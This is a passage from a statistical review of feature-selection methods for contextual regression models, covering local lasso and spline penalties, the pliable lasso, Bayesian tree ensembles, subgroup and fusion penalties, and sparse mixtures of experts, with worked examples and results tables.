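The direct way to add feature selection to a kernel method is to replace the weighted regression at each context with a weighted lasso. The geographically weighted lasso, which David Wheeler proposed in 2009, does this at each location on a map, so each location has its own set of selected features. Like the ordinary lasso, it biases coefficients toward zero, and in a small window this bias adds to the error of estimates that are already noisy.

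Local adaptive grouped regularization, the method of Brooks and colleagues, groups each coefficient's value at a location with its slopes to the east and north, so all three enter or leave the local model together. The penalty on each group is its length times a weight, which is λ divided by a power (greater than 1) of the length of the group's unpenalized estimate. With a power of 2, the weight is λ/4 for a group whose unpenalized estimate has length 2 and 100λ for one of length 0.1, so the penalty removes weak effects while shrinking strong ones only a little.

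Brooks and colleagues prove what statisticians call an oracle property. As the sample grows, the probability that the method drops the irrelevant features at a location approaches 1, and its estimates for the others become as accurate as if someone had named the right features beforehand. The guarantee concerns one location at a time and very large samples. It doesn't say that a whole map of active sets is right, and since the method fits each location separately and picks a separate λ there, two neighbouring locations can differ by chance. (Both methods are older than 2015, the year that Fontaine and colleagues give for the first local selection in varying-coefficient models.)

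Splines fit the whole function at once, which avoids that patchiness, but making the function zero over a region takes some care. A cubic spline consists of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. Between two adjacent knots, it depends on four neighbouring coefficients and is zero only if all four are zero. For example, a 24-week study divided into twelve two-week intervals needs 15 basis functions, and an effect that is absent for the first six weeks requires the first six coefficients to be zero. If a lasso sets all of these except the third to zero, the curve is nonzero throughout those six weeks, because the third basis function spans all three intervals.

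Bernardi and colleagues therefore penalize overlapping groups, one for each interval, each containing the four coefficients that shape the curve there. With non-overlapping groups of four, dropping one group would make the curve zero on a single interval and dropping two adjacent groups would make it zero on five, so a zero region of two, three or four intervals would be impossible. They developed the method for regressions in which the outcome and the predictor are both curves, but the argument for overlapping groups also applies to a single coefficient function.

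Zhong, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Locally sparse estimator of generalized varying coefficient model for asynchronous longitudinal data*, penalize the size of the coefficient curve on each interval rather than its spline coefficients. Their penalty levels off for large values, so it sets weak stretches of the curve to zero without shrinking strong ones. A second penalty keeps the curve smooth. The method is for medical follow-up data in which the outcome and the feature are measured at different visits, so it weights each pair of measurements by how close together they are in time.

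In all of these spline methods, a zero region can begin and end only at a knot, so an analyst who places knots every two weeks can't learn that an effect began in the middle of week five.

### The pliable lasso

Neither route copes well with many contextual features. Tibshirani and Friedman (2018), in *A Pliable Lasso*, give up flexible shapes and let each coefficient be a constant plus a linear function of z:

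βⱼ(z) = βⱼ + θⱼ₁z₁ + … + θⱼₖzₖ

Multiplying this by xⱼ turns each θ into the coefficient of an interaction, a product such as xⱼz₁. With 1,000 explanatory and 10 contextual features there are 10,000 possible interactions, and most of them should be zero. The objective is

minimise (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ [ (1 − α)(‖(βⱼ, θⱼ)‖ + ‖θⱼ‖) + α Σₖ |θⱼₖ| ]

The intercept also varies linearly with z and is not penalized. The joint norm of βⱼ and θⱼ in the bracket controls whether feature j enters the model. The norm of θⱼ alone controls whether the feature's coefficient changes with context, and the absolute values control which contextual features change it. The analyst chooses λ, usually by cross-validation, and sets α between 0 and 1 to balance the group terms against the individual ones.

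The method also allows an interaction only alongside its main effect, so θⱼ can be nonzero only if βⱼ is. This follows from the shape of the joint norm. If θⱼ is zero, the norm is |βⱼ|, which has a corner at zero like the lasso penalty. If θⱼ is nonzero, the norm is √(βⱼ² + ‖θⱼ‖²), which has zero slope at βⱼ = 0 like the ridge penalty, so any nonzero gradient of the loss there makes βⱼ nonzero.

Tibshirani and Friedman illustrate the pliable lasso with 100 simulated cases, 20 features and a binary variable z. The true coefficient of x₁ is always 3. When z changes from 0 to 1, the true coefficient of x₂ falls from 5 to 2 and that of x₃ rises from 1 to 4. The fitted model gave x₁ a constant coefficient, let the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ vary with z, and gave a few other features small spurious coefficients.

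Interaction penalties with a main-effect rule work badly when a feature should drop out in only one context. Suppose the feature's coefficient is β + θz, with β = 1 and z either 0 or 1. The feature drops out at z = 1 only if θ is exactly −1. The penalty has a corner at θ = 0 but none at θ = −β, so the fit is no more likely to give −1 than −0.97 or −1.02. Recoding z so that the feature matters only at z = 1 doesn't help, because the right answer is then β = 0 and θ = 1, which the main-effect rule excludes. If z is continuous, a coefficient that varies linearly with z is zero at only one point, so the feature can't drop out over a range of contexts.

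The earlier example, with y = x₁ + x₂ when z = 0 and y = x₃ + x₄ when z = 1, shows the size of the problem. The method standardizes z by default, which turns 0 and 1 into −1 and 1, so the true coefficient of x₁ becomes 0.5 − 0.5z. With λ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and unlimited data, the fitted coefficient is about 0.46 − 0.37z. This equals 0.83 in the first context, where it should be 1, and 0.09 in the second, where it should be 0. All four features stay in the model in both contexts, so each prediction uses four features instead of two. A heavier penalty makes this worse, because it shrinks θ more than β and the two cancel less completely. Doubling λ raises the leftover coefficient from 0.09 to 0.17.

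The pliable lasso thus selects features globally and, for each one, selects the contextual features that modify its coefficient. This second selection makes the model easier to interpret, because a coefficient function such as 3 − 2 × (region = South) is shorter and easier to understand than a spline or a neural network.

In Tibshirani and Friedman's 2018 experiments on real data, the method usually predicted somewhat better than the lasso. Its clearest success was distinguishing cancerous from normal skin tissue by mass spectrometry, with the patient's identity as z. The AUROC on test patients rose from about 94% to about 97%. New patients had no identity in the training data, so they used a classifier to assign each measurement to the most similar of 16 training patients. That classifier was wrong about 40% of the time in cross-validation.

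Test error also fell for violent crime in US states between 1977 and 2014, with 42 demographic variables as x and six groups of similar states as z. The intercept differed most between groups, and only two or three demographic coefficients varied, so much of the gain may come from the flexible intercept, as with the Beijing prices.

### Two successors from 2026

Davoudabadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparse-Group Pliable Lasso*, adapt the method to features that come in groups, such as genes on the same chromosome. They add a penalty on each whole group with its interactions, another on groups of contextual features, and an ordinary lasso penalty on the main effects. They tested it on 50 simulated datasets of 300 cases, with 12 features and 6 contextual features that really did have the assumed group structure. All three methods in the comparison found every real effect, and they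 differed in how many false ones they added:

| Method | Test error | Share of selected main effects that are real | Share of selected interactions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable lasso | 0.748 | 66% | 49% |
| Group pliable lasso | 0.764 | 50% | 31% |
| Sparse-group pliable lasso | 0.725 | 63% | 23% |

The noise alone contributes about 0.48 to each error. The new method predicts slightly better and roughly halves the error in the interaction coefficients, but more than three quarters of the interactions it reports are false. For anyone who reads the model to learn which variables modify which effects, those false interactions outweigh the gains. Moving weight from the group penalties to the individual ones (α = 0.9 instead of 0.5) improved both prediction and selection, even though the simulated data had groups. On gene data from 75 patients with a rare adrenal cancer, the plain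 pliable lasso had the lowest cross-validation error, at 0.36 compared with 0.39 and 0.43, though the errors varied a lot between folds.

Their analysis of Parkinson's disease shows how long such a model can get. It related disease status in 168 people to 101 types of gut bacteria, with 27 dietary variables as context. The fit has six main effects but 162 interactions, spread over 11 types of bacteria, so at least five types have interactions without a main effect. This can happen because the added lasso penalty on βⱼ has a corner at βⱼ = 0 even when θⱼ is not zero, so the model tends to follow the main-effect rule but can break it. An analyst could use this for local selection. If z is coded as 0 and 1 and left unstandardized, a feature with β = 0 and θ = 1 matters only when z = 1.

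Asenso, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PliableBVS*, go the other way and enforce the rule strictly. Their Bayesian version gives each main effect a spike-and-slab prior, under which the coefficient is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from a bell curve. An interaction can be nonzero only if its main effect is. The model then estimates the probability that each coefficient is nonzero, given the data, and the analyst keeps those above one half. Asenso and colleagues compared it with the pliable lasso in several simulations and on blood samples from 63 pregnant women, where the task was to predict the number of days until labour:

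| Data | Method | Main effects | Interactions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 500 features | Pliable lasso | 91 | 19 | 2.28 |
| | Bayesian version | 10 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Days to labour, 1,322 proteins | Pliable lasso | 78 | 12 | 493 |
| | Bayesian version | 13 | 3 | 377 |

The simulated data contain ten real main effects and eight real interactions, so the Bayesian list is nearly perfect there. With noisier data and 20 features, the Bayesian model found 91% of the real effects. The pliable lasso found 99% but also selected many more false ones. In the labour data the typical error is about 19 days against 22, but this gap is weak evidence because the errors varied so much over the ten random splits. The Bayesian model's much shorter list is more convincing. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since the pliable lasso's λ was chosen by cross-validation, which tends to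 favour models with too many features.

The Bayesian version doesn't add local selection. Its interactions are either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution, which gives θ = −β probability zero.

### Tree ensembles for each coefficient

Straight lines miss effects that jump at a threshold or depend on two contextual features jointly. Ghosh and colleagues' sparseVCBART instead models each βⱼ(z) as a sum of regression trees, 50 by default. A regression tree sends z through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether age is below 60, and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution over trees and uses simulation to draw many sets of trees that are plausible given the data. The spread of the draws gives intervals for each coefficient.

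Two priors provide the sparsity. One acts on the explanatory features. All the leaf values in the trees for feature j come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

(τuⱼ)² c² / (c² + (τuⱼ)²)

where τ is a scale shared by every feature, uⱼ is a scale for feature j alone, and c is a cap. With c = 2, a τuⱼ of 0.01 gives leaf values a standard deviation of 0.01, and the whole function is almost flat at zero. A τuⱼ of 20 gives a standard deviation of 1.99, so strong effects suffer little shrinkage. An earlier version of the method, VCBART, applied the same shrinkage to every function.

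The other prior acts on the contextual features. Each coefficient function has its own probabilities of splitting on z₁, z₂ and so on, and the prior favours putting most of the probability on a few of them. One feature's coefficient can then depend on age alone while another's depends on region and income.

The main theoretical result concerns contraction, which is how fast the plausible functions approach the true ones as data accumulate. Ghosh and colleagues show that the squared distance shrinks at the minimax rate given earlier, apart from a factor of log n. The exponent for each function contains sⱼ, the number of contextual features that function depends on, whereas the exponent in the theory for the earlier VCBART contained the total number of contextual features offered. With 10,000 cases, r = 1, and two relevant contextual features out of 20 offered, the rate is 0.01 with the new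 exponent and 0.43 with the old one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem requires that active features not be close to linear combinations of one another, that the contexts be spread fairly evenly, and that the number of contextual features grow more slowly than log n. The last condition excludes problems with more contextual features than cases, although Ghosh and colleagues present the method as suitable for them.

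The simulations used 1,000 training cases, 20 contextual features and either 3 or 50 explanatory features, with 25 datasets for each setting. The main text gives the errors and the coverage (the share of 95% intervals that contain the true coefficient) only in plots, without the values. With 3 features, all of them relevant, the new method and VCBART performed almost identically. With 50 features, most of them irrelevant, the new method had a much smaller error. For an irrelevant feature, its estimates and intervals stayed close to zero, while VCBART's fluctuated around zero. Both had better coverage than the non-Bayesian methods. None of the competitors was a sparse method such as the pliable lasso, so the comparison shows only that shrinkage helps when most features are irrelevant.

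Sampling from the model took about 11 seconds with 3 features and under 3 minutes with 50, slightly less time than VCBART in both settings. A kernel estimator and a method that uses one tree per coefficient couldn't produce intervals for the 50-feature problem within 72 hours.

Ghosh and colleagues tested selection on data from a randomized trial in which canvassers talked to voters to reduce prejudice against immigrants. The data cover 4,921 voters, with 99 contextual features and two treatment indicators, and the researchers added 18 columns of random noise. The estimated scale uⱼ was above 3.5 for both treatments and below 1.7 for every noise column. The scale separates the treatments from the noise, but only by about a factor of two, and random noise is easier to reject than an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one.

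The scales never reach zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp bend in the plot of scales. Since each scale applies to a whole function, the method can identify features that are irrelevant in every context, but not features that are irrelevant only in one region. The 95% intervals can't identify these either, because each is valid for a single context, not simultaneously across a region.

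### The link to kernel regression

Any model whose coefficients are linear in fixed functions of z is also a kernel method, and this can make it much cheaper to fit. Write φ(z) for the vector of basis functions and let β(z) = Bφ(z), where the matrix B has one row per explanatory feature and one column per basis function. The prediction is

ŷ = Σⱼ Σₗ Bⱼₗ xⱼφₗ(z) = bᵀψ

where b lists the entries of B and ψ lists all the products xⱼφₗ(z), the joint features. Fit b by ridge regression with penalty λ‖b‖², and stack the joint features of the n cases as the rows of a matrix Ψ. The solution is b = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀy. Because (ΨᵀΨ + λI)Ψᵀ = Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI), the same solution is b = Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, and the prediction for a new case becomes

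ŷ = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

The matrix K = ΨΨᵀ holds the inner product of the joint features for every pair of training cases, and k holds the same for the new case and each training case. For cases a and b the double sum factorizes:

K(a, b) = Σⱼ Σₗ xₐⱼφₗ(zₐ) x_bⱼφₗ(z_b) = (xₐ · x_b) × (φ(zₐ) · φ(z_b))

Two cases are similar only if they are similar in both x and z. If φ(z) is an indicator for each category of z, the second factor, φ(z)·φ(z′), is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, and the method becomes a separate ridge regression for each category. Adding a constant feature of 1 to φ makes the factor 2 within a category and 1 between categories, so each category's fit also uses data from the others. With 40 features, 1,000 basis functions and 500 cases, the kernel form needs a 500 × 500 matrix instead of 40,000 coefficients.

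Yao and colleagues describe this result as a standard fact about ridge regression in their comparison of statistical models and neural networks. It requires squared-error loss, basis functions fixed before fitting and a ridge penalty on B. The formula above also assumes that all cases count equally. With case weights w₁, …, wₙ, the i-th diagonal entry becomes λ/wᵢ instead of λ. With a logistic loss, the effective weights change during fitting, and a network that learns φ from the data has no fixed kernel.

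Unlike the local regression described at the start of the section, which solves a new problem at every context, kernel ridge regression solves one problem for all contexts.

For sparse models, the ridge penalty is the identity's most restrictive condition. It sets no coefficient to exactly zero, and the identity no longer holds if a lasso or group penalty replaces it. Kernel ridge regression can therefore estimate how coefficients change with context, but it uses every feature in every context.

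## Dividing the data into regions: subgroups, trees and mixtures of experts

Kernels and splines suit coefficients that change gradually. The alternative is to divide the contexts into a few regions and fit one linear model in each. Local selection then needs no special penalty, because a separate lasso in each region can select different features. But the analyst has to find the regions and have enough cases in each.

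### A separate lasso for each subgroup

If the analyst already knows the groups, say twenty hospitals, the simplest method is to fit one lasso per hospital. But each lasso then has fewer cases and needs a larger penalty λ. Suppose there are 100 independent standardised features and the noise has variance 1. With m cases, each least-squares coefficient has a standard error of about 1/√m, and the largest of 100 estimates whose true coefficients are zero is roughly √(2 log 100 / m). The lasso's λ has to be about that large to exclude irrelevant features, so it is about 0.07 for 2,000 pooled cases and 0.30 for 100 cases in each of twenty hospitals.

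Suppose one feature has a true coefficient of 0.3 in every hospital. The pooled lasso easily selects it. In the separate fits, its estimate clears the threshold in about ten of the twenty hospitals. Someone comparing the lists of selected features would conclude that the hospitals differ, although the feature's coefficient is the same in all of them and its selection varies only by chance.

Some of the estimation error that comes from dividing the data is unavoidable. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, study K linear models with d coefficients each, where a rule picks or weights the models for each case. With n cases the estimation error is of order Kd/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee a smaller order. Sparsity in their title means using few models per case, not few features. Using a single model per case doesn't lower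 the bound, because each model's coefficients must still be estimated from the cases assigned to it. The bound assumes that the K models can be anything. An analyst who expects most coefficients to be zero, or the groups to resemble one another, may be able to do better.

### Penalties that share data between groups

Yao and colleagues give the general objective for related groups as the sum of all the groups' losses plus λΩ, where Ω is a penalty that ties the groups' coefficients together. The choice of Ω determines what the groups share.

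One choice is the data shared lasso, which writes the coefficient in group g as β(g) = β + δ(g), a common part plus a deviation, and puts a lasso penalty on both. If a feature matters in only one or two groups, the common part and most deviations stay at zero, so the feature drops out of the other groups. If it matters in all groups but one, the method will almost never drop it from that group, a weakness it shares with the pliable lasso.

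A fusion penalty avoids this by charging for the coefficients themselves and for the differences between them. For two groups A and B, Ω becomes

λ₁(|β(A)| + |β(B)|) + λ₂|β(A) − β(B)|

With independent standardised features and equal group sizes, the solution has a simple recipe. Move the two least-squares estimates towards each other by λ₂ each, stopping at their average if they meet, and then soft-threshold both by λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.15:

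| Least-squares estimates, A and B | Separate lassos | With the fusion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| 1.00 and 0.05 | 0.90 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.10 |

In the first row, the penalty does what it is meant to do and gives two similar groups one coefficient estimated from both. In the second row, it puts the feature back into group B, where the feature probably has no effect. Sharing data between groups therefore conflicts with selecting features separately for each group, so the analyst has to tune λ₁ and λ₂ together rather than fix one and search over the other.

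### Letting a tree find the groups

Often nobody knows the groups. Model-based recursive partitioning builds them from the contextual features:

1. Fit one linear model to all the cases.
2. For each contextual feature, test whether the coefficients are stable when the cases are sorted by that feature.
3. If the strongest evidence of instability is significant after correcting for the number of tests, split the cases on that feature, at the threshold where two separate models leave the smallest total squared error.
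4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 within each part, and stop when no test is significant or a part has too few cases.

The test in step 2 multiplies each feature by the model's residual in each case. Least squares makes these products add up to exactly zero over all the cases. Their running total over the sorted cases fluctuates near zero if the coefficient is constant, but drifts away and comes back if the coefficient changes.

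In the two-context example, the pooled model gives all four features a coefficient of 0.5, so the product of x₁ and the residual averages 0.5 when z = 0 and −0.5 when z = 1. With 100 cases in each context, the running total climbs to about 50 and then returns to zero. Chance alone would typically move it about 9 from zero by that point, so the test easily detects the split.

It can also miss a split completely. Suppose the coefficient of x₁ is 1 when two yes-or-no contextual features agree and −1 when they differ, with all four combinations equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves an average coefficient of zero on both sides, so neither test detects a difference, and the tree stops at the first step with a model that uses no features.

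Ordinary least squares keeps every feature in the final parts, so a tree alone doesn't select features locally. A simple fix is to build the tree with least squares and then run a lasso in each part. The order matters because the standard test for splits assumes that the products of residuals and feature values add up to zero, and a lasso's products don't. Building the tree with least squares also requires the number of features to stay well below the number of cases in the smallest part, and three rounds of even splits leave only 300 of 2,400 cases in each part.

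### Mixtures of experts

A tree puts every case firmly in one part. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, allowed partial membership. Their model has K simple predictors, called experts, and a gating function that computes K weights for each case. (These weights apply to whole models, unlike the feature gates of a later section, which apply to single features.) With linear experts and normal noise, the probability density of the outcome is

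p(y | x, z) = Σₖ gₖ(z) · N(y; xᵀβₖ, σₖ²), with gₖ(z) = exp(wₖᵀz) / Σₗ exp(wₗᵀz)

N is the normal density with the expert's prediction as its mean. The formula for gₖ is the softmax, which turns any K scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the 1991 model, the experts and the gating function usually saw the same inputs. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, let the inputs differ and found that how the model divided a vowel recognition task depended strongly on the gating function's inputs. Giving x to the experts and z to the gating function turns the mixture into the kind of contextual linear model described here.

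Earlier systems minimised the squared error of the blended prediction. Each expert then has to cancel whatever error the others leave, so its coefficients make no sense on their own, and many experts end up active for every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead used the likelihood above, which trains each expert to predict the whole outcome. It also makes experts specialise faster than minimising the weighted average of their squared errors does. Suppose two experts have equal weights and their predictions miss by 2 and by 3. With the weighted average, the gradient for each prediction is proportional to its error, so the worse expert moves faster. With the likelihood and a noise variance of 1, the gradients are 1.85 for the better expert and 0.23 for the worse, so the better expert moves faster to fit the case.

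Their test used four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two resonance frequencies per recording, 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight experts, each able to draw only a straight boundary, classified 90% of the test cases correctly, as did ordinary neural networks of about the same size. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data (1,124 and 1,083, against 2,209 and 2,435). In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with weights of practically zero, which helps when the goal is a short list of models.

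### Fitting by expectation-maximization

The 1991 paper used gradient descent. Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, replaced it with expectation-maximization (EM), which Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, describe as significantly faster in experiments. For linear experts it goes as follows:

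1. Start from rough guesses for the experts and the gating function.
2. For each case, compute the probability that each expert produced it, given the outcome. These probabilities are the responsibilities. Each equals gₖ(z) times the expert's density at y, divided by the sum of the same product over all experts.
3. Refit each expert by least squares, with the responsibilities as case weights, and update its noise variance.
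4. Refit the gating function by a logistic regression of the responsibilities on z.
5. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

For step 2, suppose the gating weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the experts predict 1 and 3, both noise variances are 1, and the outcome is 1.5. The responsibilities are then 0.54 and 0.46. The second expert has the larger gating weight, but the first has the larger responsibility because its prediction is closer to the outcome. The outcome of a new case is unknown, so the prediction uses only the gating weights and is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4.

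With exact updates, the likelihood never falls from one round of EM to the next, but EM can settle on a solution that is only locally best, so analysts run it from several starting points. Step 4 has no closed-form solution with a softmax gate, so each round contains an inner loop. Xu, Jordan and Hinton point this out in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* and propose a different form of gating function to remove the inner loop.

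### Selecting features in the experts and in the gating function

A lasso penalty can apply separately to the experts and the gating function. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures-of-Experts Models* (2018) subtracts from the log-likelihood a lasso penalty on the experts' coefficients, and both a lasso and a squared penalty on the gating coefficients. Setting expert coefficients to zero shortens the models that people read, and setting gating coefficients to zero shortens the rule that chooses among those models. The method includes the squared penalty because strong correlation between features can affect the gating coefficients in particular.

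Only steps 3 and 4 of EM change. Step 3 becomes a weighted lasso, which for uncorrelated standardised features means soft-thresholding each coefficient at

λσₖ² / nₖ, where nₖ is the sum of expert k's responsibilities

An expert responsible for fewer cases therefore gets a shorter list of features merely because it has less data. With λ = 30 and σₖ² = 1, the threshold is 0.1 for an expert responsible for 300 cases and 0.6 for one responsible for 50. Using a separate λ for each expert, proportional to √nₖ, makes the lists comparable.

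Abbas Khalili proposed a similar penalty in 2010, but his algorithm approximated it, and a feature whose coefficient reached zero could never come back. In the 2018 algorithm, such a feature can return. *Regularized Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures of Generalized Linear Experts* (2019) extends the approach to outcomes that are counts or categories, and *Regularized Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures of Gaussian-Gated Experts Models* (2019) applies it to a gating function built from normal distributions. *Horseshoe Mixtures-of-Experts (HS-MoE)* (2026), a related Bayesian method, gives each gating coefficient its own scale as well as a shared one, much as sparseVCBART does for explanatory features.

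An expert's weight can depend on a feature even if that feature's coefficient for the expert is zero in the gating function. If the coefficient of age is zero for the second expert and positive for the first, the second expert's weight still falls with age, because all the weights add up to 1. Age is irrelevant to the choice of expert only if its coefficient is the same for every expert.

*An l1-Oracle Inequality for the Lasso in Mixture-of-Experts Regression Models* (2020) shows that if λ is above a stated bound, the fitted distribution of outcomes comes about as close to the true one as the best trade-off between fit and total coefficient size allows. This guarantee is about prediction and doesn't ensure that any expert selects the right features.

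### Soft weights undo the sparsity

Suppose the lassos have worked and each of three experts uses three features, none of them shared. For a case with gating weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is the sum of the last column:

| Weight | Expert's model | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | 1.2x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ |
| 0.3 | x₄ + 2x₅ − x₆ | 0.3x₄ + 0.6x₅ − 0.3x₆ |
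| 0.1 | 3x₇ + x₈ − 2x₉ | 0.3x₇ + 0.1x₈ − 0.2x₉ |

The mixture's prediction depends on nine features, and none of its coefficients matches the corresponding one in an expert's model. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, this is true in every context, even where the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Each prediction therefore uses all nine features used across contexts, so the mixture no longer selects features locally.

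Hard routing uses only the expert with the largest weight. In this example, that leaves three features, with exactly the coefficients printed for the first expert. However, the prediction can jump at the boundary between experts. For a patient with x₁ = x₃ = 1, x₅ = −1 and all other features at zero, the first expert predicts 3 and the second −2. If the first expert applies up to age 60 and the second after that, this patient's prediction drops by 5 when they pass 60.

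Switching from soft to hard gating can also reduce accuracy substantially. With independent standardised features, the predictions of the blend in the table and of the first expert alone differ by a mean squared 1.64. If the blend is the truth, routing to the first expert adds 1.64 to the error, which is more than half of the blend's total variance of 2.84. The blend adds the same error if the first expert is the truth, and which of the two is closer to the truth depends on the data.

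A steep gating function is a compromise. With two experts whose scores differ by s(z − c), both weights exceed 5% only within 2.9/s of the boundary c. If z runs from 0 to 1 and s is 30, that band covers about a fifth of the range. Outside it, one expert's short model closely approximates the mixture's prediction but doesn't match it exactly, which matters if somebody has to reproduce the predictions by hand.

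### When one expert is better than a blend

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out when each rule performs best. The paper was motivated by large neural networks, but its argument also covers linear experts. It considers two situations.

When each region of contexts has one expert that predicts well there, the error of hard routing is the error of those experts plus the error from learning the boundaries from data. Soft weights blur the boundaries, and the bound on the resulting error shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of experts.

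In the second, the best predictor within a region is a blend of two experts. If the blend's squared error is lower by δ than that of even the best single expert for each case, hard routing has a squared error at least δ higher than the blend's in that region, however much data there is. Soft weighting, or routing to the best two experts, avoids this extra error, but with three features per expert, a reader would still have six features to interpret.

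Learning the gating function is about equally difficult under both rules, so this kind of sparsity is no reason to expect estimation to be harder or easier.

Linear scores can only produce straight boundaries between regions. He and colleagues show that a gating function with linear scores can't separate a disc from the ring around it, while one with quadratic scores can. An inner city surrounded by suburbs has this shape, so an analyst who gives the gating function longitude and latitude should also give it the squared distance from the city centre.

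A soft mixture can predict well even when its individual experts are estimated badly, because errors in one expert can offset errors in a similar one. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, bound the error in each expert's own function rather than in the overall prediction. Under soft mixing of k experts, the bound grows as Δ^−(2k−2), where Δ is the distance between the two most similar experts. With three experts, halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16. With hard routing to one expert, the bound on the function in use doesn't depend on Δ. These are upper bounds that assume a known number of experts and known noise, so they don't prove that soft mixtures do this badly, but they are a reason to distrust the printed coefficients of two soft experts that look nearly the same.

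### Two interpretable versions from 2026

*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines experts of different types: a shallow decision tree, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws a straight boundary with the widest possible margin) and a quadratic discriminant (which models each class as a Gaussian distribution and so draws curved boundaries). EM fits them together. Instead of running the inner loop in step 4, it fits a single linear regression that predicts the gap between the responsibilities and the current weights from the inputs, then moves the gating coefficients in the direction of the regression coefficients.

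They compared this with a mixture that contains only trees and with a random forest, an average of many deep trees that nobody can read. Each dataset got ten random splits into 75% training and 25% test data. With trees of depth three, four of the eight real datasets and the average over all eight came out as follows:

| Data | Random forest | Trees only | Mixed types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 0.789 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
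| Wine variety | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sonar, mine or rock | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rice variety | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.896 |

Mixing the types barely changes the average at this depth. With trees of depth two the gain is larger, 0.896 against 0.882, but more than half of it comes from the census data. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because whenever one type handled over 90% of the cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that type by itself and reported the better of the two accuracies. The gain was clearer on artificial data built to suit curved boundaries, for instance 0.69 against 0.64 for four overlapping clouds, but there the quadratic discriminant handled every case, so the mixture had become a single model.

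The share of cases that each type of classifier handles can help an analyst choose a model. The linear classifier handled 90% of the census cases, which suggests trying a plain linear model first. However, these mixtures don't give short explanations, because each prediction is a weighted blend of all three types and only the trees limit the number of features. On the sonar data, which have 60 features, the quadratic discriminant handled two thirds of the cases, and it needs 60 means and 1,830 variances and covariances for each class.

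In *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression*, Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas (2026) use linear experts and a hard switch that selects one expert for each input. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light sent through the skin. A standard device uses one regression for all skin shades and is less accurate on darker skin, so they suggest a separate regression for each range of shade.

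Their simple contextual neural network does this with one contextual feature and a set of thresholds. It starts with the linear model for the first range. At each threshold, a pair of units adds the difference between the next range's model and the previous one's. If the model is x below the threshold and 3x above it, the pair adds 2x. One unit computes max(0, 2x + b) and the other max(0, b), with b large enough to keep both positive, so their difference is 2x. Below the threshold, a third part of the network subtracts a large number inside both brackets, so both units return zero.

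In the experiment, z was uniform between −1 and 1 with thresholds at −1/3 and 1/3, and the single explanatory feature had a random slope in each range. Each of the 50 simulations used 1,500 cases for training, 1,500 for validation and 3,000 for testing. The contextual network had 37 parameters and was compared with ordinary networks of 37 and 67 parameters. It had a lower average error than the ordinary network of the same size, and its error varied less between runs. The median errors were similar, so the advantage came from fewer bad runs. The 67-parameter network had the lowest error of the three.

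The true function in this experiment has at most eight parameters: two thresholds and three pairs of intercept and slope. A tree that searches for the thresholds directly would estimate only those eight, but the experiment did not compare the network with such a tree. The network also does not select features, though fitting a lasso within each range after the thresholds are set would add this.

### When a few regions suit the reader

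An index card can hold three linear models of three features each, plus a rule for which one applies. People can compare the models side by side, argue about whether a coefficient belongs, and give each model a name. This is harder with nine coefficient curves, and if the coefficients depend on several contextual features, they can't be drawn as curves.

The accuracy lost by cutting a smooth change into steps is often small. Suppose a coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the range of z, with 2,400 cases and noise variance 1. Using K equal regions adds an error of about 1/(12K²) from the steps and K/2,400 from estimation:

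| Regions | Added error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.005 |
| 24 | 0.010 |

Seven regions perform best, but four are only 0.002 worse, a difference that is negligible compared with the noise, and four models are much easier to print. Twenty-four regions perform worse than four.

Regions suit data that already come in categories, such as hospital departments or product lines, and effects that switch abruptly, as they may when a machine changes its mode of operation. They are a poor choice when people fall close to a boundary and care about the result. Two flats on opposite sides of a street can get quite different valuations, and an applicant who is a month too old for one model can reasonably ask why a different one applies. The thresholds can also be uncertain. If a split at age 55 fits almost as well as one at 60, a rule that gives only 60 looks far more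 precise than the data allow. Refitting the tree to resampled data shows how much the threshold varies, and that range is worth printing next to the models.

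## The contextual lasso: a neural network that outputs sparse coefficients

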